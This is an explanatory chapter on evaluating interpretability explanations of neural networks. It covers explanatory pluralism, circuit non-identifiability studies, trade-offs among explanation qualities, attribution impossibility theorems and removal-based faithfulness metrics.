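Explanatory pluralism is the view in philosophy of science that accounts with different aims or levels of detail can all be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) compares scientific models to maps. What a map includes depends on its purpose, but people can still check it against the territory. A road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be accurate even if they have almost nothing in common.

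Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this view to neural networks. In biology, one account of a brain circuit may treat a cell's firing as a single step, while another explains that step by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, and neither account replaces the other. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should likewise stop assuming that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, for example, return coarser or finer features depending on the researcher's settings, which looks like a fault only if one set of features has to be the real one. In an invented case, one autoencoder might return a single feature for repeated names, while another returns separate features for repeated first names and surnames.

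The right level of detail depends partly on the user's plans. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that someone who wants to make crude changes to a model may accept a different level of detail from someone who wants to guarantee its performance. Yao (2021) writes in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that different types of explanation have different criteria for success, so a single ranking of all methods would mix those criteria.

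In *Why integrative pluralism?*, Mitchell discusses the division of labour among honeybees. One biologist may ask why it evolved and another may ask what triggers a particular bee to change jobs, and their answers do not compete. Two answers to the same question would compete, so pluralism does not make every explanation acceptable. Mitchell also argues that researchers at different levels cannot ignore one another. The causes they study interact, so their accounts have to fit together when they explain an actual colony. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more permissive and allows several explanations of one event without any account of how they are related.

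Mitchell's stricter view suits interpretability better, because all the accounts concern the same weights and researchers can intervene on them. Suppose an account based on features implies that removing a particular feature will make the model finish the apple sentence with "John", while an account based on attention heads implies that the model will still write "Mary". At least one of these accounts is wrong, even if they describe the model at different levels of detail.

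A permissive attitude also leaves room for abuse. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a malicious practitioner could defend an unfair decision by selecting whichever explanation suits them. A lender could do this by choosing the reference input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sensibly lets people choose the question, the form of explanation and the measure of error to suit their purpose, but treats which explanation then fits best as a matter of fact. People can still rig those choices, but disclosing them lets readers notice. Even when the choices are fixed, there may not be a single best explanation, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found incompatible explanations that met the same goals and criteria.

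### Questions to ask before calling two methods rivals

An evaluator can find most false conflicts by asking the following about both methods:

- What behaviour does the explanation cover? An attribution list for one loan applicant and a circuit averaged over thousands of sentences have different scopes, and so may two circuits found on different sets of sentences.
- What is the comparison? It may be a reference input of zero, an average applicant or a sentence with one name changed.
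- What does a high score mean? It could be a steep slope, a large share of the output, a large loss after removal, or a concept that is easy to read.
- How well does the best explanation of this form fit the model? If the answer is "badly" for both methods, a richer form of explanation is more useful than a choice between them.
- What does the user want to conclude? *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) sorts explanations into four nested levels by what they make a claim about, and each level needs its own justification. Evidence about which features usually matter, for example, does not establish the mechanism inside the model.
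- Is there an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results? A probe's accuracy predicts nothing about an ablation, so those two results cannot conflict. If one circuit implies that switching off a particular head will change the answer and another implies that it will not, they are rivals, and the evaluator can switch off the head.

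## Checking whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Two methods can answer the same question about a model with incompatible explanations that fit the model equally well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. If you know only the sum of two numbers, for example, you cannot work out either number, however precisely you measure the sum. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to interpretability by calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Two explanations are incompatible in this sense if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.

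### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

That paper tested identifiability on networks small enough to check every circuit. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A network can compute XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. Both algorithms give the right answer for all four possible pairs of inputs, so we can't tell from the network's answers alone which one it uses.

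The researchers therefore looked inside the network, first by searching for circuits:

1. They listed every circuit that connects the inputs to the output.
2. They ran each circuit by itself, with the rest of the network removed, and kept the ones that computed XOR perfectly. There were 85.
3. For each of these, they worked from the inputs to the output and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that would fit each neuron's activations.

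The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

The number is large partly because a gate is either on or off, while an activation can be any number, so the researcher has to choose a threshold. In an example from the paper's appendix, a neuron's threshold is 0.151 in one reading and 0.397 in another. The neuron counts as on whenever the two inputs are equal under the lower threshold, but only when both inputs are 1 under the higher one. Both readings meet the standards, but they give different accounts of what the neuron detects.

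Other differences are trivial. For example, two readings of the same circuit differ only in how the last neuron would respond to a combination of signals it never receives. The total of 45,543 therefore overstates the number of meaningfully different explanations.

In the second search, the researchers started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could carry out their intermediate steps. They tested each alignment with the swapping procedure described earlier for the apple sentence. In 159 alignments, including some for each algorithm, the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction for every pair of inputs, so a perfect score under intervention was not enough to identify which algorithm the network used.

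### From tiny networks to language models

The researchers then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons wide, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one valid reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. These medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Apart from this exclusion, the circuit counts are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

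Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. The researchers had expected a reduction because a network with more tasks should use its activations more efficiently. Language models are far wider than these networks but also do far more tasks, so these results are hard to extrapolate to them. A somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

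There is a theoretical reason to expect many circuits for the same behaviour in large models too. Twenty connections have more than a million subsets. If, for illustration, the model's answer depends only on which of 1,000 ranges their combined output falls into, many subsets must fall into the same range and produce the same answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) develops this kind of argument into a claimed proof that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. An existence proof does not establish how often discovery methods return such circuits.

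Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons, although nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" as the intermediate step and "Scar" as the answer. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba".

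Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

These subsets may not be rival explanations. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if all 12 together push the answer more than twice as far as necessary, two separate halves can each push it far enough. Confidence would also matter, because a less confident answer needs a smaller push.

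### Sampling noise is a different problem

Non-identifiability would remain even with infinite data, which distinguishes it from the variation that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled their inputs. The XOR result is a clear case of non-identifiability because there are only four basic inputs and the researchers checked every circuit.

To find out where instability comes from, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was about half its average effect. The fast gradient-based estimates that most researchers use varied more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average.

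Averaging over more inputs reduces this noise. If the standard deviation is half the average, the typical error in the average is 5% with 100 inputs and 0.5% with 10,000. But a discovery method must either keep or drop each edge, so small errors can change the circuit. Suppose a method keeps edges with an average effect above 1.00, and two edges have true averages of 1.02 and 0.98. The method will often get one of them wrong with 100 inputs, but will almost always get both right with 10,000.

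An evaluator can repeat a method on larger and larger samples. If the circuits converge, the earlier differences were estimation error. If they settle into two or more distinct groups, non-identifiability becomes more likely. Méloux and colleagues sometimes saw signs of such groups in GPT-2 small, but they note that a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

### Different circuits that do the same work

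Two different circuits may also each capture part of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their circuits from five Pythia models. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions in each model, 75 in all.

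Circuits for words in the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for words in different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, and in four of the five models the circuits for rarer words were larger. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structures might conclude that the models process rare and common words separately.

To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges that appeared in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy. They then calculated:

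transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

If the added edges did something specific to rare words, they would help little with common words, and the ratio would be close to 0. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was at least 81% in every model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

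Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were correct on 92.1% of prompts for more common words, but circuits for more common words were correct on only 71.7% of prompts for rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

The researchers also checked whether the tests could detect two mechanisms when both were present. As a positive control, they trained ten small models on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for different rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same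 rule. Transfer efficiency was about −0.06, so the edges for one rule did not help with the other.

The evidence is good for this copying task, but limited beyond it. The study covers one family of models and relies mainly on one extraction method, ACDC. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%, but did not repeat all the tests. The positive control shows that the tests can detect a large, built-in difference, but they might still miss a subtler natural one. The researchers also cannot tell whether the models contain several routes to the answer or ACDC has several equally good ways to trim a single route.

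### Different settings that give different claims

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same account. Using GPT-2 small and the task from the apple sentence, Mahale varied seven settings, including the ablation method, the metric for scoring circuits and the threshold that determined their size. Every option came from published work.

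One option did not run, which left 15,840 specifications, or combinations of settings. Fewer than half of these (7,561) produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. For each of those circuits, a fixed program generated a claim based on the circuit's size and the layers that most of it came from. A typical claim was "late layers, sparse", and the program generated nine different claims in all.

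Mahale summarised the disagreement with two numbers. The flip rate is the chance that two specifications, picked at random, give different claims:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that give a claim, N is the total number of specifications, and the sum runs over the claims. The modal share is the fraction of specifications that give the most common claim. For example, if ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three claims (invented numbers), the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 69%, and the modal share is 50%.

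In Mahale's results, the flip rate was 73.2%, and with nine claims it could not have been much higher than 89%. The modal share was 41.1%, below the 80% that Mahale's most lenient standard requires for filing a claim. The most common claim attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, with a share of 28.5%, attributed it to late layers.

Sampling noise explains very little of this. Changing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, had almost no effect on the flip rate. The scoring metric mattered most, but the flip rate was still 59.4% when Mahale compared only specifications with the same metric.

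Circuit size had an even larger effect. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and size was part of the claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%.

Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model, so it always gives the same claim. This made random circuits, with a flip rate of 67.7%, seem more consistent than discovered ones. Among circuits of equal size, random circuits had an average flip rate of 42.3%, against 27.5% for discovered ones, so the discovery methods do pick up some information about the model. However, random circuits with 500 to 2,000 edges were still more consistent than discovered ones.

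Mahale also checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same examples. Pairs of circuits agreed in 60% of cases, but two circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, and so are not merely different versions of one mechanism.

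This preprint has one author and covers one model and one task. In its favour, Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment. Mahale plans a replication on a Pythia model but has not yet run it.

### Why the two studies might differ

The most obvious difference between the studies is what they varied. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the extraction method and its settings fixed for each model. Mahale changed the method, including the ablation and the metric, and those choices change which question a circuit is used to answer. Some of the 73.2% therefore probably reflects different questions.

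The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's smallest circuits, which had only ten edges and made up a third of the total, were right about 51% of the time. Disagreement between such poor circuits is not evidence of non-identifiability. Many of them may have passed because of the metric. About half of the surviving specifications measured how much damage removing the circuit causes, and almost every specification with that metric passed. A circuit with few edges can score well on this metric if those edges are necessary for the task, even if they can't do it alone.

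The conflict may also be smaller than Mahale claims. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in which some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the answer. A small circuit might include only the later heads, while a large one includes both groups. "Early layers" and "late layers" could then describe different parts of one mechanism. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers when the circuits were the same size.

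The kappa result may not distinguish the two studies, even though it looks like the strongest evidence against a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Those circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time, so they would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples by chance. Their kappa might therefore be close to zero as well.

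Mahale's kappa may also be unreliable, because it is only meaningful if both circuits are run on the same prompts, and two of the seven settings changed the prompts. Comparing the circuits' results on different prompts would give a kappa near zero, however similar the circuits were.

A better test would take Mahale's most accurate circuits, match them for size and metric, and run the transfer test on shared prompts. If the edges found under one setting helped equally under the others, the circuits would probably be versions of one mechanism; otherwise, the case for several mechanisms would be much stronger.

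### Whether an explanation has to be unique

When several explanations fit the evidence, one response is to demand stricter criteria, such as choosing the simplest explanation. However, several explanations may be equally simple. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also questions whether having one extra component is a good enough reason to reject an explanation that is completely different from the simplest one.

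*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes different remedies for two causes of the problem. When the observations are too weak to rule out explanations, researchers can narrow the kinds of explanation they allow. When the model actually has several routes to the same answer, which the paper calls overdetermination, they need more varied interventions.

In the earlier example, either of two attention heads is enough for the model to answer "Mary". A circuit with the first head and a circuit with the second are equally small and equally accurate, so a researcher cannot use simplicity to choose between them. But suppose the researcher switches off each head separately and then both together, and the answer changes only when both are off. Neither circuit predicts this pattern, but the explanation that either head is enough does, so the extra interventions support it over both circuits.

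Stricter criteria can take a lot of work to check. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that a single working example can show that a circuit of a given size is sufficient. To show that no smaller circuit is sufficient, researchers have to rule out all the smaller ones. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the other main type of component) in total, and there are 620,620 ways to choose three of them. Some disagreements may also be impossible to settle. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

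The other reply is to accept several explanations if they are equally good for predicting and controlling the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a dispute over a method that searches for an algorithm's variables in a model's activations. Critics warned that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered that its explanations still let people predict and change the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also favours this pragmatic view, but warns that explanations that fit the tested cases equally well may predict different behaviour in new ones.

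Whether two explanations are "equally good" therefore depends on their intended use. In the two-head example, either one-head circuit would correctly predict "Mary" on ordinary sentences, so someone who only wants predictions could use either. An engineer who wanted to remove the behaviour would fail with either circuit, because switching off one head leaves the other working. The engineer needs an explanation that correctly predicts what this intervention will do, though not necessarily a unique explanation of the whole model.

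When several explanations remain, it is sensible to rely on what they have in common, though requiring all of them to agree may be too strict. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. Even a majority rule would not support a claim about where GPT-2 small handles the names in the apple sentence, because in Mahale's figures 48% of the specifications pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones.

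## Choosing which qualities the explanation needs

When several explanations of a model fit the evidence, an evaluator needs another reason to prefer one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations of the same model with contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that without agreed criteria, researchers must either suspend judgement or fall back on personal preference.

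Papers often use the same word for different qualities, so it is clearer to define each quality by what would show that an explanation lacks it.

| Quality | An explanation fails if |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It misdescribes what produces the output, for example by crediting a word that the model ignores |
| Plausibility | Its intended readers do not find it convincing |
| Completeness | It leaves out something that contributes to the behaviour |
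| Minimality | It includes a part that it could lose without any cost |
| Stability | A tiny change to the input alters the explanation but not the model's behaviour |
| Consistency | A second run with another random seed or data sample gives a different explanation |
| Generality | It fits the examples behind it but not new ones |
| Falsifiability | No experimental result would count against it |
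| Intelligibility | Readers cannot use it to work out what the model will do |
| Cost | It takes more time or computing power than the user can afford |
| Usefulness | People do their task no better with it than without it |

Other lists divide the qualities differently. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers by Nauta and colleagues, proposes twelve properties and recommends evaluating them separately. It uses "correctness" for faithfulness and "coherence" for plausibility. The review excludes running time because it doesn't directly affect an explanation's quality, although it still matters when choosing between methods.

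Studies that use the same list of properties may still test them differently. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classification, adopts several of the twelve properties but measures coherence by how much different explanation methods agree. Two methods with the same flaw would score well on that test, while a faithful method that disagreed with both would score badly.

### Completeness, minimality and simplicity

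For attribution methods, completeness usually means that the scores add up to the right total, but Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if removing any group of its components has a similar effect on the circuit alone and on the full model. In the earlier example, either of two attention heads is enough for the model to answer "Mary". A circuit with only the first head gives the right answer, but it is incomplete because removing that head stops the circuit from giving that answer and leaves the full model's answer unchanged.

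Adding the second head solves this problem but seems to violate minimality, because the new circuit still outputs "Mary" if either head is removed. But Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality allows the researcher to remove other components before testing a head. Each head is necessary once the other is removed, so both belong in the circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, though, that some circuits cannot be faithful, complete and minimal at the same time.

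Their own criteria come from the philosophy of science. They first require an explanation to be falsifiable and to give a step-by-step causal account of real parts of the model. They then give most weight to simplicity, to fruitfulness (success on data the researcher did not have when forming the explanation), and to being hard to vary.

The last idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who illustrates it with explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false. But a believer could replace the characters with other gods and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because changing its details would change its predictions.

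Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here P(data | E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. E is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. A circuit with an idle head fails this test, because deleting the head makes the circuit simpler without making it less accurate. A circuit that lacks an important head also fails if the accuracy gained by adding the head would outweigh the added complexity. The score therefore balances completeness against minimality, but the balance depends on how the researcher measures complexity.

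Different measures of complexity can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with 10 active features from a set of 1,000, while another uses 8 from a set of 1,000,000. The second description uses fewer features but needs more bits, about 160 compared with 100, because identifying each feature takes about 20 bits in the larger set and 10 in the smaller one.

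### Where the qualities conflict

A perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the full record of the calculations a network performs on an input. The record is accurate, causal, falsifiable and consistent, and it is even a proof that this input produces this output. But it is as complicated as the network itself, so it does not help anyone understand the network.

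One way to deal with this is to score accuracy and simplicity together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs, a method from Gross and colleagues (2024) that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model. A better explanation proves a higher minimum or reduces the computation needed to check the proof. Running the network on every possible input also gives a tight result, but takes a great deal of computation. Researchers do not yet know how to get informative results from compact proofs for much larger models.

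Stability is also worth little by itself. A method that returned "income matters most" for every loan applicant would produce stable, consistent, short explanations with little compute, but they would not depend on the model at all.

Stability can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a model's score rises with income up to $60,000 and then falls. A slightly higher income would help an applicant who earns $59,000 and hurt one who earns $61,000, so a faithful explanation has to give these similar applicants opposite advice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions that vary continuously with the input can give wrong advice near such turning points.

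*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a lender records both monthly and annual salary. One model relies on the monthly figure, and an equally accurate model, trained with a different random seed, relies on the annual one. A faithful ranking would have to put a different feature first for each model, so it would not be stable across training runs. Calling the features tied would avoid the contradiction but leave the ranking incomplete. Software has checked the proof, which is good evidence that the logic is sound, but the check doesn't show that every user needs all three qualities.

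Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a person to get a different decision, involve other trade-offs. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists qualities such as making a small change, changing few features and being realistic. In an invented example, a rejected applicant might qualify by earning $2,000 more and owing $1,000 less, or by earning $8,000 more with the same debt. The first is a smaller change, but the second changes only one feature. Stefanowski and his collaborators generate many options, discard those that are worse overall, and use a formula to choose among the rest without asking the user. This is efficient, but the applicant may know that she can reduce her debt and cannot get a large raise.

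People's preferences are a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful, because people can find a false explanation persuasive and a faithful one absurd. Stefanowski describes a survey of 148 people about explanations of animal photos. They tended to prefer the explanations that matched the features they expected, such as an elephant's trunk.

### Why attractive axioms do not ensure good predictions

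Axioms, such as those that Sundararajan and colleagues turned to, might seem to avoid these trade-offs. Bilodeau and colleagues studied two popular ones:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output on the real input minus the average output on the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

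Integrated gradients and SHAP (the standard implementation of Shapley values) satisfy both axioms. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether such attributions let a user predict what happens when one feature changes by a limited amount. For example, the user might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower a loan score. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference inputs include values outside the range that the user is asking about.
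2. The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways inside that range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between the two answers satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the rule's worst-case probability of being right when the first answer is true, and sensitivity is its worst-case probability of being right when the second is. A coin flip gets ½ for each, and no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

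An example with one feature and invented numbers shows why. Suppose three models score applicants by income alone, the reference input is an income of zero, and the applicant earns $50,000. Under completeness, each model's attribution to income must equal its score at $50,000 minus its score at zero.

| Model | Score at $0 | Score at $50,000 | Attribution | Effect of $1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
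| A: rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.01 |
| B: rises to 0.6 at $30,000, then falls | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.005 |
| C: falls to 0.4 at $40,000, then rises | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.01 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but a raise helps the applicant in one and hurts her in the other. Models A and C respond to a raise in the same way, but their attributions have opposite signs. The proof constructs models like these for any attribution and any local behaviour, and linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

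Completeness requires the attribution to account for the whole difference in score between this applicant and someone with no income. That difference depends on the score at zero income, which doesn't show how the next $1,000 would change the score. This theorem is more troubling than Han and colleagues' earlier proof that an explanation that fits one neighbourhood must fail in some other, because it concerns the neighbourhood the user asked about.

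However, it is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range, and compared the model's response with the response predicted from the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments, both at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying features that affected the output. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tasks with tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, which may have had too little effect for a fair test.

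There are several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. For example, if the model is linear, an attribution does reveal the effect of changing a feature. In the earlier loan example, income had a score of −0.3 because the applicant earned $30,000 less than the average applicant. Dividing −0.3 by −30 gives the correct effect, +0.01 per $1,000.

The plain gradient also works for small enough changes, because it measures the slope at the input. For model B, it would correctly show that a slightly higher income lowers the score. But it can fail for larger changes, such as one that crosses a turning point.

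The most general solution is to change the input and run the model again, but this can take many runs. For a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect of the watermark with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For one applicant's income, however, a few runs may be enough, and the lender could test the raise she has in mind.

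### Matching the qualities to a purpose

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that the right explanation depends on whether the user cares about one decision or a general pattern, how much time they have, and what they already know. A doctor at a bedside needs an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days to study one. The paper presents these factors as hypotheses to test, and the priorities in the table below are also judgements.

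| Purpose | Typical question | Most important qualities | Less important qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What should I change to remove this fault? | Faithfulness, usefulness, low cost | Plausibility, minimality |
| Auditing for hidden behaviour | Could the model do something that its tests have missed? | Completeness, generality, falsifiability | Minimality, low cost |
| Informing a person affected by a decision | Why did the lender refuse me, and what would change its decision? | Faithfulness for this case, intelligibility, stability | Generality, a full account of the mechanism |
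| Scientific understanding | How do models of this kind do this task? | Generality, falsifiability, simplicity | Speed, immediate usefulness |

An auditor should worry most about what an explanation leaves out. A circuit that reproduces the model's answer on, say, 99% of inputs might be excellent for studying ordinary behaviour, but the behaviour the auditor is looking for could be in the other 1%. Someone debugging a model can tolerate gaps as long as the explanation reveals the fault. For them, an implausible explanation may be the most valuable kind, because it can expose something nobody expected.

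The affected person has less chance to catch a false explanation than a developer does. Stability matters because people with nearly identical applications should get similar reasons, unless the model treats them differently.

The purpose also affects how to evaluate an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanations.
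- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. For example, laypeople might see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a measurable proxy, such as the number of features in an explanation.

The first level is the most direct test of usefulness but the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate after studies with people have validated them. Stefanowski reports that proxies dominate the literature.

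This ordering makes sense for usefulness and intelligibility, but not for faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg warn, human judgements of an explanation measure its plausibility. The appropriate test of faithfulness is therefore an experiment on the model itself, even when the evaluator can afford a large human study.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim make a strong case for judging explanations by results. If an explanation is meant to improve diagnoses, then better diagnoses are direct evidence that it succeeds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and treat practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, which they consider a sign that an explanation is true. They note that researchers have tested sparse autoencoder features on practical tasks, such as making a model forget information and building robust classifiers.

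Jacovi and Goldberg reply with a fictional system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answer more when the highlights look sensible, so they make better decisions. But the highlights do not reflect how the model reached its answer, so better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

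This example shows that an unfaithful explanation can be useful, but the users only need to know whether to trust the answer. A green or red light would give them that information without misrepresenting the model's reasons. The highlights would also mislead anyone who used them for another purpose, such as an engineer trying to find out why the model makes mistakes.

An engineer who tries to fix a fault by switching off an attention head because a circuit includes it is relying on that explanation to be accurate. If the fault disappears, that is some evidence that the head belongs in the circuit, although switching off other heads might have worked too. An explanation's usefulness is evidence of its faithfulness only if the explanation would be unlikely to help if it were false.

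Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. The +0.5 for income in models A and B is correct, but the applicant cannot learn from it whether a raise would help. Faithfulness should come first when someone will act on an explanation's claims about the model, but the explanation has to be faithful about the point that matters for their decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view of faithfulness allows for this. An applicant deciding whether to seek a raise needs a reliable answer about her income, but not a complete account of the model.

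## Testing input attributions by removing inputs

A feature attribution implies a prediction about how the model would behave on a different input. If "Mary" matters most to the model's answer, removing "Mary" from the sentence should change that answer more than removing "store". Most faithfulness tests for attributions check predictions of this kind, much as ablation does for components inside a model. These tests require only the explanation and the ability to run the model, so an evaluator can use them to score any two attribution methods.

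### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the input features by their attribution scores and choose the top few.
2. Remove those features, by deleting them or replacing them with a neutral value, and run the model on the rest.
3. Run the model on the chosen features alone.
4. Compare both outputs with the output on the full input.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, turned these comparisons into two scores:

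comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the top features)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(top features only)

Here p is the probability of the answer the model chose on the full input. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing important features should lower p. Lower sufficiency is better, because the important features alone should be enough to keep p high. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

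The two scores can favour different explanations. For example, an invented model reads a text of three words, a, b and c. If at least one of a and b is present, the model outputs 0.9 with c and 0.6 without it. Otherwise it outputs 0.5. Its output on the full text is therefore 0.9.

| Words named | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
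| c | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| a | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| a and c | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

If an explanation can name only one word, c scores best on comprehensiveness and a scores best on sufficiency. The output is high only when c is present, but c has no effect by itself. The word a has some effect by itself, but b can replace it. The two metrics still disagree if the explanation can name two words, because a and b together have the best comprehensiveness while a and c together have the best sufficiency.

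Researchers also have to decide how many features to remove. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) follows the original benchmark and averages the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. Sun uses the top one to five tokens of short prompts and the top 1 to 5% of long ones, and replaces probabilities with their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, so the scale can change which texts affect the average most.

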